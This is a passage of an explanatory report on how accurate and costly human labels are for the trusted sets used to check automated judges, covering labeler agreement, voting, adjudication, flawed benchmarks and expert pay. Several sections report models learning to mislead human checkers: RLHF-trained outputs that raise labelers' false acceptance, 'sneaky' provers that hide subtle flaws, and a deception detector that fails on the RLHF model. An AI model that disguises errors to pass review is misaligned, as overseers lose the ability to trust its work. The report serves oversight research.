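The labeler has to go through the steps of such work, as with the desktop recordings in Lù and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues counted a solution as correct whenever its final answer was correct, so their figures don't measure how often checkers miss a bad step that leads to a correct answer.

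### What lower accuracy costs

When a developer gets less accurate labels for the same money, labeling has in effect become more expensive, because restoring the old accuracy means paying for more time or more reviewers.

The programming labelers' false acceptance rate rose from 29.6% before the training to 47.9% after it. If two people checked each program, either could reject it, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss a fault 23% of the time (0.479 × 0.479). That is lower than the rate before the training, but it takes twice the person-hours. For question answering with the general reward, two reviewers would still pass 49% of wrong answers, so the developer would need a third to get below the original 46.7%.

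These estimates are optimistic because reviewers tend to miss the same errors. The programming labelers' verdicts correlated more strongly with the results of the two easiest tests (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49). A second person who also relies on simple tests will catch few errors that the first missed. The rule also makes it more likely that someone will mistakenly reject a correct program.

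Giving labelers more time might work better. At an ordinary reading speed, a 5,000-token passage takes about a quarter of an hour, five times as long as the labelers had. Wen and colleagues did not test longer limits, so their experiment does not show how much accuracy would improve with more time.

It would be cheaper to find the misleading outputs automatically and spend the extra hours only on those. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model.

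If the developer doesn't pay for better labels, the trusted set can make a judge seem more accurate than it is. Suppose that 100 patches are faulty and the judge passes 40 of them, but human labelers mistake 48 of the 100 for working patches. If 30 of the judge's 40 mistakes are among those 48, the set records only 52 faulty patches, of which the judge passes 10. Its false acceptance rate appears to be 19% when it is 40%. This error grows as the judge and the labelers miss more of the same faults.

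### Can models learn to write work that is easier to check?

A more capable model could also make a labeler's job easier by writing a shorter proof, citing the exact passage that supports a claim or supplying tests with its code. Checking a solution can be far easier than finding one. Zhou and colleagues mention factoring, where finding the prime factors of a large number is hard but multiplying them to check the result is trivial.

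This helps most when the labeler can run the check without trusting the model. For example, a labeler can check a proposed factorization by multiplying the factors. Checking a citation requires someone to read the source, and tests help only if they cover the cases where the code fails.

Developers can also train for legibility, meaning how easily a reader can tell whether a solution is right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using grade-school math problems and models from the GPT-4 family. They first confirmed that training a model only to get the right answer can make its solutions harder for people to judge in limited time. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging more legible ones.

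Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover is then rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The next verifier trains on solutions from both roles, which makes it harder to fool. The small verifier stands in for a human reader, on the theory that a solution a weak model can check will be easier for a person to check.

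Tests with people supported this theory. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately, because the sneaky ones contained increasingly subtle flaws. The same process that makes good work easier to confirm can therefore teach a model to disguise errors better. A developer would use only the helpful role, but that model still makes mistakes, and a trusted set needs accurate labels for them.

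The improvement lasted through several rounds of optimization, but only while training continued to reward legibility. Kirchner and colleagues found that optimizing for correctness alone made solutions less legible, so a later round of ordinary training could undo the gain. Their method also needs problems with known answers, which are plentiful in school mathematics but scarce in work for which developers have to hire experts.

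Training for legibility also lowered accuracy. The model trained in the game solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for one trained only for correctness (Kim and Lee, 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*). Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check while keeping the same answer.

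In Kim and Lee's test on school mathematics, the solver reached 57.0% accuracy and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a model trained in a version of the original game reached 22.3%. The translations also tended to become shorter and better organized over the two rounds of training. However, Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to judge.

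Translation also has a problem when the solver is wrong, because the translator has to keep the solver's answer and present it in a clear and orderly form. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that the translator is then doing the same job as the sneaky translator, trying to get a wrong answer past the verifier. In theory a perfect verifier would still reject the answer, but a human labeler with limited time might not. If the policy is an agent, a clear summary of its run doesn't prove that the agent did what the summary describes, so the labeler still has to check the summary against the transcript.

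## How many people must check each item before its label can be trusted?

Two qualified people can read the same output carefully and label it differently, and a developer who pays for only one label won't see the disagreement. Second and third opinions expose such mistakes and correct some of them, but each adds another reading to the cost of renewing the labels. For pass-or-fail labels, three people are often enough if each is usually right and they tend to make different mistakes, but a developer can't count on either condition with long transcripts and proofs.

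### How often do labelers agree?

For *LongRCA Bench*, 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science looked for the earliest error that made each agent run fail and named the role responsible, such as the planning or web-browsing agent. The runs averaged 156 steps. More than one student labeled 294 of them, which gave 310 pairs of labels to compare.

| What the two students had to match | Pairs that matched |
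|---|---|
| Responsible role | 66.1% |
| Step, within five either way | 50.3% |
| Exact step | 40.3% |

In 38.1% of the pairs, the chosen steps were more than 20 apart, so the students had probably blamed different errors. An error in these runs can be easy to miss. In one run, a travel-planning agent recorded nightly prices as the cost of a two-night stay. Later steps reused the figure, and a check that corrected another part of the budget left it unchanged. The instructions told the students to choose the step that introduced the error, but they first had to notice it among dozens of reasonable-looking steps.

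Two students can both be right about the step only if they agree, so both were right at most 40.3% of the time. If they worked independently, the average student was right on at most about 63% of the runs, since 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.40.

Some of the higher agreement on roles is luck, because a run has far fewer roles than steps. Statisticians remove the luck with a measure called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

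Kappa is 1 when labelers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Always guessing the most common role for each type of task would match the final *LongRCA Bench* labels 40.3% of the time. If chance agreement between students were that high, their 66.1% agreement on roles would give a kappa of (0.661 − 0.403) / (1 − 0.403) = 0.43. That is barely higher than for exact steps, where chance agreement is close to zero and kappa is about 0.40.

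Kappa also shows why high raw agreement means less as a policy improves. Suppose two engineers agree on 90 of 100 patches. If each passes half of the patches, they would agree on 50 by chance, and kappa is 0.80. If each passes 90, they would agree on 82 by chance, and kappa is only 0.44. In the second case, they agree on most patches because most are good, but of the 15 patches that at least one engineer fails, both fail only five.

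Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more labelers. Qi and colleagues used it to measure how well three people agreed on the errors in 50 failed runs. The labelers had to tie each error to explicit evidence, such as a violated instruction, and write down their reason, yet kappa was only 0.538. If each labeler marked 40% of the steps as wrong, for example, two of them would agree on about 78% of steps. When they judged what happened to each error later in the run, kappa fell to 0.378.

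For their main dataset, Qi and colleagues asked three labelers to find the one decisive error in each run. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.91 for customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 for coding runs, which averaged 120. The coding figure excludes 24 of the original 110 runs because all three labelers chose different steps. The published agreement rate implies that the labelers were unanimous on 43 of the remaining 86 runs and split two to one on the other 43. Across all 110 runs, a pair of labelers agreed only 52% of the time on average. All three labelers had also seen the same suggestions from three AI models, which may have raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

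These labelers disagreed about where a run went wrong, not about whether it failed. A developer who needs only pass-or-fail labels can ignore some of this disagreement, because two people may fail the same patch for different but equally good reasons. Agreement on where the error occurred matters when the judge scores individual steps or the developer wants to know what to fix.

### What does a vote add?

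Suppose each labeler is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. In a group of three, all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five labelers, it is right 94.2% of the time.

| Each labeler is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
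| 95% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

Each extra pair of labelers corrects fewer mistakes than the last. If 200 transcripts take two hours each to read, using one labeler per transcript requires 400 hours and leaves about 40 wrong labels. Using three requires 1,200 hours and leaves about 21, and using five requires 2,000 hours and leaves about 12. Going from one labeler to three therefore takes about 42 extra hours per corrected label, and going from three to five takes about 87.

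The developer can save some readings by using a third labeler only when the first two disagree. The result is the same as a majority vote of three, because a third vote can't overturn two that match. If each labeler is right 80% of the time, two labelers disagree on 32% of outputs, so the average falls from 3 readings per output to 2.32.

Majority voting makes labels less accurate if labelers are wrong more often than right, as they were on one set of persuasive answers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. It also helps little when competent labelers all miss the same errors. Suppose one output in ten contains a flaw that every labeler overlooks, and each labeler is right 89% of the time on the rest. Each labeler is still right 80% of the time overall.

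| | Independent mistakes | Shared blind spot on 10% of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| One labeler is right | 80% | 80% |
| Two labelers agree | 68% | 82% |
| Majority of three is right | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| Majority of five is right | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Limit with ever more labelers | 100% | 90% |

The blind spot raises agreement while lowering the accuracy of the vote. A developer who looked only at agreement would prefer the second group. Labels can therefore be wrong even when agreement is high, although low agreement does prove that many are wrong.

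Labelers with different training or tools may have fewer blind spots in common. One engineer might read the code while another runs it.

### Can a senior expert settle the disagreements?

In *LongRCA Bench*, two experts went back to the original records whenever students disagreed. This process, called adjudication, can work for labels such as the location of an error, where a vote often produces no majority. But it requires a disagreement, and 747 of the 1,041 runs in the main labeling round had only one complete student label. The team also re-examined every run at the end and removed 60 of 1,200.

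Two labelers who are each right 80% of the time can be paired with an expert who is right 95% of the time and reads only the outputs on which the two disagree. If all mistakes are independent, the labelers are both right on 64% of outputs, both wrong on 4%, and split on 32%. The expert labels 95% of the splits correctly, so 94.4% of the final labels are right. A majority vote of five such labelers is about as accurate but takes more than twice as many readings.

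The same expert working alone would do slightly better, at 95%, with one reading per output. If every reading takes the same time, adjudication saves money only when the expert charges more than about 2.9 times a labeler's rate. Below that rate, the developer should hire the expert to read everything, provided the expert has the time.

Shared blind spots also make adjudication less accurate. With the 10% blind spot from the table, accuracy falls from 94.4% to 88%, because the labelers agree on those wrong labels and the expert never sees them. To check for this, the developer can have the expert review a random sample of outputs on which the labelers agreed. A sample of 50 should contain about three wrong labels if mistakes are independent and about seven if the blind spot exists.

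Some research teams drop disputed items instead, which is cheaper but can leave very few. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) started with 39 AI-written proofs of research problems, each refereed by two or three mathematicians. They discarded one AI system's proofs, which each contained many errors. From the rest, they kept only proofs whose referees all agreed that major revision was needed or all agreed that the proof was essentially flawless. That left 16 proofs, of which three were correct. A judge that wrongly rejected one of those three would have a measured true acceptance rate of 67%.

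Dropping disputed outputs also makes a judge look better than it is, if the judge struggles with the same outputs as people do. Suppose a judge errs on 10% of clear outputs and 40% of disputed ones, and 22% of outputs are disputed, as in the coding runs labeled for Qi and colleagues. Its overall error rate is 16.6%, but its measured error rate would be 10% if the disputed outputs were dropped. It would be better to keep them, mark them as uncertain and report the judge's results on them separately.

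Imperfect labels may still be good enough for comparing judges. *LongRCA Bench* repeatedly chose at random which of the students' conflicting labels to count as correct, and one automated method came first in all 10,000 draws. But that method had a large lead, finding the exact step in 24.1% of all runs compared with 13.2% for the runner-up. Ranking two judges that differ by only a percentage point or two would require much cleaner labels.

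### 200 proofs in 500 hours

Instead of taking a vote, a developer can have one person label an output and others review the label. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematical proofs in *Hard2Verify*. They collected 200 proofs by three leading models of the time for 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. The data company Turing supplied 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field.

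The annotators marked each of the 1,860 steps as right or wrong. They had the official solutions and could search the web, run calculations and consult language models. Reviewers then checked the labels in three rounds.

Grading a proof took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took 63, though the slowest took up to four hours. At 153 minutes each, 200 proofs would take 510 hours, which fits the "over 500 hours" that Pandit and colleagues report. The 63 minutes therefore seem to cover all three rounds of review, or about 21 minutes per round. Three independent gradings would have taken 4.5 hours per proof instead of about 2.5.

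A review can be faster than a fresh grading because the reviewer starts from someone else's labels, but in TRAIL the reviews took longer than the labeling. If each review corrected half of the remaining wrong labels and introduced no new ones, three rounds would reduce an initial error rate of 20% to 2.5%. That assumption may be optimistic, since reviewers may accept wrong labels that look plausible. A developer could test it by planting some wrong labels and counting how many the reviewers catch.

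A proof counted as correct only if every step was right, and a step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as wrong even if its own logic was sound. One mislabeled step can therefore change the label for a whole proof. The proofs averaged about nine steps. If an annotator labels each step correctly 98% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, a flawless nine-step proof gets nine correct labels only 83% of the time (0.98⁹). In the other 17% of cases, the annotator wrongly fails the proof unless a reviewer corrects the error.

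In this dataset, it was also easier to agree that a proof was wrong than to agree on where it went wrong. Pandit and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a judge, and it rejected 94% of the proofs that people had rejected. But it identified the same first wrong step as the annotators in only 63% of those proofs.

### Reference answers from experts can be wrong too

Many benchmarks replace the labeler with a reference answer or a set of tests. Experts then have to check each problem only once, and a computer can score any number of outputs. But if the reference answer or tests are wrong, they can mislabel outputs from every model that attempts the problem, and collecting new outputs doesn't fix the error.

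Expert mathematicians wrote and peer-reviewed the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI reported that a second round of expert reviews on a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the set, and a month later *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

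The two estimates may use different definitions of an error, but that alone is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. A reviewer who follows the author's solution instead of solving the problem independently can easily accept the author's mistake. Epoch's update doesn't give the number of reviewers or hours, but its dates suggest that the human part of the work took about a month.

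The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had a more thorough initial check. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of those 500, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently. At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that rejected working patches.

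That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because a model is more likely to fail a problem with broken tests. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16% of the 500 had flawed tests, even if the other 362 had sound tests. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were invalid.

Three experts per problem probably missed so many faulty tests because a test can look sensible until someone writes a correct patch that it rejects. Each reviewer would have had to imagine solutions that differed from the official one. Auditors with access to a strong model's failed attempts can examine such solutions directly.

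OpenAI used model attempts in this way for its next audit, of SWE-Bench Pro. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, an automated pipeline flagged suspicious tasks and AI agents investigated them. Five experienced software engineers then reviewed each flagged task independently, and OpenAI investigated further when they disagreed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the audit found roughly 30% of the tasks were flawed. If the audit covered all 731 public tasks, about 220 were flawed, and the engineers completed at least 1,100 reviews.

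Even the person who writes a question can get its answer wrong. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians, each of whom had to supply a worked solution. Writing out the solution led several contributors to correct their answers. An AI review then flagged 16 possible problems, which led to 12 mostly minor changes in wording and the removal of three questions. Later rounds of testing led to corrections of four more answers, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

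A strong model's disagreement with a label is a good reason to recheck it, but rechecking only those labels favors the model. Suppose the model, acting as a judge, and the labelers are each wrong on 10% of outputs, and on half of those they make the same mistake. Reviewing every disagreement would fix the labels that wrongly counted against the judge but leave the shared mistakes in place, so the judge's error rate would appear to be 5% instead of 10%. People also need to recheck a sample of the labels that the judge agrees with.

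### Which labels most need a second opinion?

How accurate a trusted set's labels must be depends on how rare wrong outputs are. Suppose a set contains 200 outputs, the judge accepts 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, and a single labeler mislabels 5% of each kind, independently of the judge.

| Outputs that are really wrong | Outputs labeled wrong | Of these, really right | Measured false acceptance rate |
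|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 200 | 100 | 5 | 24% |
| 20 of 200 | 28 | 9 | 44% |

The labeler is equally accurate in both rows. But when only 20 outputs are wrong, the nine good outputs that the labeler mistakenly fails make up a third of the "wrong" group. The judge correctly accepts nearly all nine, but the developer counts these as false acceptances, so the measured false acceptance rate is more than double the true rate of 20%.

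Having two more people label every output would take 400 extra readings and lower the measured rate to about 25%. Having them check only the 28 outputs labeled wrong would take 56 and lower it to about 23%. When wrong outputs are rare and labelers rarely miss them, the developer should get second opinions mainly on outputs labeled wrong.

This shortcut doesn't help with errors that the first labeler missed, because the outputs containing them are among the passes. If labelers miss 48% of faulty outputs, as the programming labelers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues did after the model's training, about 10 of the 20 wrong outputs end up among about 180 passes. Finding them requires rereading all of those passes, which takes about 360 hours at two hours each. A second labeler with the same miss rate would find only about five of the 10, so the check would take more than 70 hours of reading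 for each error found.

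## Who is qualified to label, and what do they charge?

Extra readings help only if at least one reader can see the error. A qualified labeler is therefore someone who can find the mistakes the current policy still makes, which a degree in the right field does not guarantee. As the policy improves, fewer people qualify, and they tend to charge more. In the second half of 2026, general AI trainers earned about $31 an hour on average, one large supplier reported that its experts averaged between $105 and $125, and a few advertisements offered $400 or more. In parts of research mathematics, even people who have spent years on a problem have struggled to follow a model's proof of it.

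### Why do fewer people qualify as the policy improves?

Most careful adults can check whether a short chat answer follows an instruction. The *Hard2Verify* annotators needed mathematical training to grade competition proofs, but they could compare them with official solutions. Open problems have no official solutions, so the people who can judge a proof of one are mostly those who have worked on the same problem or with the same methods. A mathematician from another branch has to learn the background first.

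In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a test consisting of ten lemmas (intermediate results) from their own current research. OpenAI published attempts at all ten. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts then rejected one proof OpenAI had been confident in, though at least five others looked likely to be correct. Google DeepMind's research agent, Aletheia, also took the test. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's proofs, which suggests that the specialists did not always agree.

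A person can also stop being qualified without losing any skill, because the models improve. The Swedish business site Dagens PS describes Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for the data company Surge AI. He writes problems he is convinced no model will solve within two years, then gets an answer from the latest ChatGPT in half an hour. Writing hard problems is a different job from labeling, but both depend on knowing where the model goes wrong.

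A developer can test candidates by giving them outputs with known faults and counting how many they find. The faults should come from the current model or a recent one, because someone who catches nine in ten of an old model's errors may catch far fewer of a new model's. But a qualified person has to find those faults first, so few will be available for the newest and hardest work.

### Who has checked OpenAI's 722 manuscripts?

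On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete formal proof, which a computer can check. An OpenAI representative said the company had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

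Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error broke the argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The company says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals. The article, from November 29, still mentions only three withdrawals.

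That number is a poor measure of how many manuscripts contain errors, because a withdrawal happens only when someone has found a mistake, reported it and failed to repair it. Liu and his collaborators ran their own checking program, OSVerify, on 11 of OpenAI's preprints and report that all 11 contained mistakes that OpenAI's internal model had overlooked. Eleven preprints aren't enough to establish an error rate for the whole release, and a proof with a mistake may still be repairable. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about results without a formal proof.

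Reading the manuscripts is slow even for people who know the problem well. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for most of her career. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), by her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes her first reaction: "it's impossible to read it without AI help." She had asked an OpenAI model, Astra, to state two of the paper's central claims, and it had to assemble them from passages all over the text. Aaronson wrote this the day after the release, when almost nobody had understood any of the proofs. Infobae also mentions a senior mathematician who could not understand the paper on one of his favorite problems.

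Using a model to read the paper may save hours, but it can also make the label less independent. If the reading assistant and the judge tend to miss the same errors, the expert may approve those errors too.

Some manuscripts also depend on others. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page paper on whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. An expert who finds no fault in the paper has therefore confirmed its result only if two further papers, in other specialties, are also right. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of 38 of the 372 groups, found similar dependencies and listed several headline proofs it had not independently checked, including this one.

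The best-documented human checks concern AI-written results outside the October 6 release. They needed small groups of exceptional people:

| Result | Who checked it | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| A disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture (May) | Nine mathematicians | They verified the argument and wrote an explanation |
| A solution to one form of the Navier–Stokes problem (September 8) | A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge | Four weeks later, they showed that the formal proof does not match the written paper |
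| A proof that Yang–Mills theory, a basis of particle physics, is mathematically sound (October 26) | Five physicists, led by a Nobel laureate | After 15 days, they accepted that the formal proof addresses the right problem |

The physicists did not vouch for the 1,147-page written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying of it, "we do not claim to fully understand." The Cambridge finding is less damaging than it sounds, because Hansen thinks the formal proof does solve the problem, though by a different route from the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. In both cases, people still have work to do even when a computer has checked every step.

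All these times are in calendar days. Nobody seems to have published how many hours the reviewers spent or how many of the 722 manuscripts a qualified person has read in full. On November 23, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, another famous conjecture in computer science, and OpenAI added nine more papers a day later. As of November 27, there was no public record of a full human review of either proof, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

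A developer renewing a trusted set would not normally choose outputs this hard. But reviewers were easier to find than usual for this release, because the papers were public, the problems were famous and many specialists were willing to look at them for free.

### What do experts charge?

Most AI developers hire experts through suppliers. One of the largest is Mercor, a San Francisco company whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Dagens PS cites an average rate of $111 an hour from Mercor's website and a figure of about $125 that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, gave Fast Company magazine. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports about $105. All three figures come from Mercor.

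Higher rates usually come from advertisements. In October 2026, Bloomberg reported offers of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to the business site PYMNTS. That is the top of an advertised range, and most lawyers can expect far less. An Italian lawyer told Fast Company that his legal assignments start at about $80 an hour. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, lists the hourly rates that dozens of recruiters advertise.

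| Type of labeler | Dollars per hour | What the figure is | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI trainers | 31 | Average, compiled by Mercor from three job sites | Dagens PS, second half of 2026 |
| All Mercor experts | 105 to 125 | Averages stated by Mercor | Dagens PS and Al Bayan, second half of 2026 |
| Doctors | 110 to 250 | Mercor's advertised range | Dagens PS |
| Finance specialists | 60 to 180 | Mercor's advertised range | Dagens PS |
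| Lawyers | 60 to 150 | Mercor's advertised range | Dagens PS |
| Civil rights attorneys | up to 400 | Advertised maximum | PYMNTS, October 2026 |
| Condensed matter physicists | 170 | Advertised rate | PYMNTS, October 2026 |
| Software engineers | up to 120 | Advertised maximum | PYMNTS, October 2026 |
| Mathematics and science, open to US residents | 90 | Median of advertised rates | AITraining.jobs, November 7 to December 4, 2026 |

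People spent 153 minutes grading and reviewing each *Hard2Verify* proof, which would cost about $230 in pay at $90 an hour. A research proof would cost more to grade, but there are no published hours from which to estimate how much more.

Pay depends as much on the recruiter as on the profession. For mathematics and science jobs open to US residents, the median rate was $114 at AfterQuery and $37 at Invisible. In the category that combines law, medicine and finance, it was $300 at Surge AI, 12.5 times the $24 at Volga Partners. Some of that gap must come from differences in seniority and in the work, since Surge AI has advertised for investment bankers, management consultants and partners in venture capital firms. So a developer can't budget for experts by profession alone.

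### Is a specialist worth the higher rate?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a generalist charges $50 for an hour's reading and finds 30% of the faulty outputs, while a specialist charges $200 and finds 80%. For the price of one specialist, the developer could hire four generalists and fail any output that at least one of them rejects. If the generalists miss faults independently, together they find 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, of the faulty outputs, nearly as many as the specialist.

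But generalists probably miss many of the same faults, because seeing them takes specialist knowledge. Suppose half of the faulty outputs look fine to every generalist, and each generalist finds 60% of the rest. Each still finds 30% overall, but four together now find only 49% (0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴)), and no number of generalists can find more than 50%. Four readers also have four chances to reject a good output by mistake. Once most of the remaining faults take specialist knowledge to see, the specialist is the cheaper choice despite charging four times as much.

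### What does the worker earn, and what does the developer pay?

The advertised rate differs from both what workers earn per hour and what developers pay. Workers may spend unpaid time on tests and interviews, so someone who does five unpaid hours and then 20 paid hours at $100 an hour earns $80 an hour overall. Dagens PS relays complaints about unpaid tests, interviews that led to no work, and an account closed while the worker was still owed $3,000. It also cites a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle about a company that promised Swedish-speaking labelers at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn reported earning as little as €3. Complaints posted online don't show how common such treatment is. A doctor who works for Mercor told Fast Company that his rate there matches his pay as a physician.

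The developer pays the supplier's margin on top. Mercor does not appear to publish one, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. It says it pays its experts more than $4 million a day, or about $1.46 billion a year, and that in June its gross revenue passed $2 billion a year. If the two figures cover the same period and all the revenue comes from expert work, experts receive about 73% of what clients pay:

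buyer's price = worker's rate / share of revenue paid to workers

At Mercor's stated average pay of $111 an hour and an expert share of 73%, the client would pay about $152 an hour (111 / 0.73). If the $4 million applies only to working days, the experts' share falls to about 52% and the client's price rises to about $213. Either way, a budget based on advertised pay would be too low. In return for its margin, the supplier finds and screens the experts, which the client would otherwise pay for as part of the fixed cost.

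### Are rates rising, or are developers hiring costlier people?

The average price of labeling can rise even if no one's rate does. If a developer buys 80% of its hours from general trainers at $31 an hour and 20% from doctors at $180, it pays about $61 an hour on average. Splitting the hours equally between the two groups raises the average to about $106.

The few available figures fit this explanation better than a general rise in rates. In January 2026, Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reported that a dermatologist could earn up to $250 an hour through Mercor. Later in the year, $250 was still the top of Mercor's advertised range for doctors. Al Bayan found a Mercor offer of up to $350 for a psychiatrist, but psychiatry is a different specialty and the work may have been different too. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform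 for online research and data work, but it gives no earlier share.

Mercor's three averages can't show a trend either, because they come from about the same time and the company may have calculated them in different ways. Testing for a trend would require several years of rates for one specialty, at one level of seniority and on one platform. AITraining.jobs recalculates its rates every day, so it could eventually have enough data, but its published figures cover only 28 days.

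A developer whose policy has moved from chat to medicine will pay more the next time it renews its trusted set under either explanation, but the two lead to different forecasts. If specialists' rates are stable, the cost of renewal should level off once the developer is hiring the right doctors, at least until the policy's errors require doctors with rarer expertise.

### Which limits can't money remove quickly?

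Foody says that demand from AI developers is three to four times what Mercor can supply. Mercor has an interest in this claim, because appearing short of staff helps it recruit workers and raise money from investors. A shortage that large in every field would probably push rates up quickly, yet Mercor still advertises for lawyers from $60 an hour. The claim is more plausible for particular specialties, where higher pay can attract the few existing experts but can't produce new ones within a year.

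Recruitment takes time even when candidates are plentiful. Mercor's applicants go through a video interview conducted by an AI, and some must share their screen to show their work. They then have to learn the developer's instructions and practice applying them until they are consistent. In the desktop-recording project by Lù and colleagues, calibrating the reviewers added enough extra passes to triple the hours. The supplier also has to make sure people do the work themselves. Mercor installs time-tracking software partly for this reason, and a spokeswoman told Mint it had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI's output. A trusted set labeled that way would compare one model's judgments with another's.

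Confidentiality further reduces the pool of labelers, because a developer usually wants to measure a policy before releasing it, and some academics won't agree to keep the outputs secret. When OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain problems are, it asked two of the researchers who proposed it and another leading theorist to examine the proof. They signed no confidentiality agreement and took no payment, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. They could work openly because OpenAI had already published the proof. They also stressed that taking part did not mean certifying the result.

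The people who know a problem best often have a stake in it. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on Navier–Stokes when OpenAI announced its solution, and they accused the company of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Alpöge also works for Anthropic, a competitor. Whether or not the accusation is true, OpenAI could hardly have hired either of them as a neutral reviewer. Choosing reviewers also creates problems. AGMAI, an independent panel of mathematicians that advises on AI, warned companies in October against deciding in advance who sees a result first, because this gives some people unequal access, biases the selection and lets the company benefit from its reviewers' reputations.

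Some specialists refuse to do the work. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Others have teaching, patients or research and can spare only a few hours a week. Suppose reading a set of proofs takes 200 hours and only five people can do it, each for four hours a week. The work will take ten weeks, and doubling their pay shortens it only if they agree to work more hours a week. By the time they finish, the developer may have trained a newer policy. Fame helped OpenAI get around this limit, because reviewers can earn academic credit for explaining a celebrated proof. They wouldn't earn that credit for checking the 150th patch in a trusted set.

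### Does demand fall once a model has learned the specialty?

Suppliers' projects in a specialty shrink once the model has learned the skill well enough, according to press reports summarized by Al Bayan. A speech and language specialist who worked with Mercor said the model learned so quickly from her corrections that it depended less on her expertise within weeks. If this is typical, experts no longer needed for training could become available for labeling, and their rates might fall.

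The evidence is thin, and it concerns people hired mainly to teach the model. After the teaching ends, a developer still needs a trusted set to measure how often the judge is wrong on the new policy. The same experts may not be able to supply it. Once a model has learned a specialist's corrections, its remaining errors are ones the specialist did not correct, perhaps because they were rare or because nobody noticed them. The developer may then need someone more specialized, or the same person for longer. If the original experts have left, it also has to pay again to recruit and train their replacements.

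## How many expert labels are needed, and how far can an automated judge reduce them?

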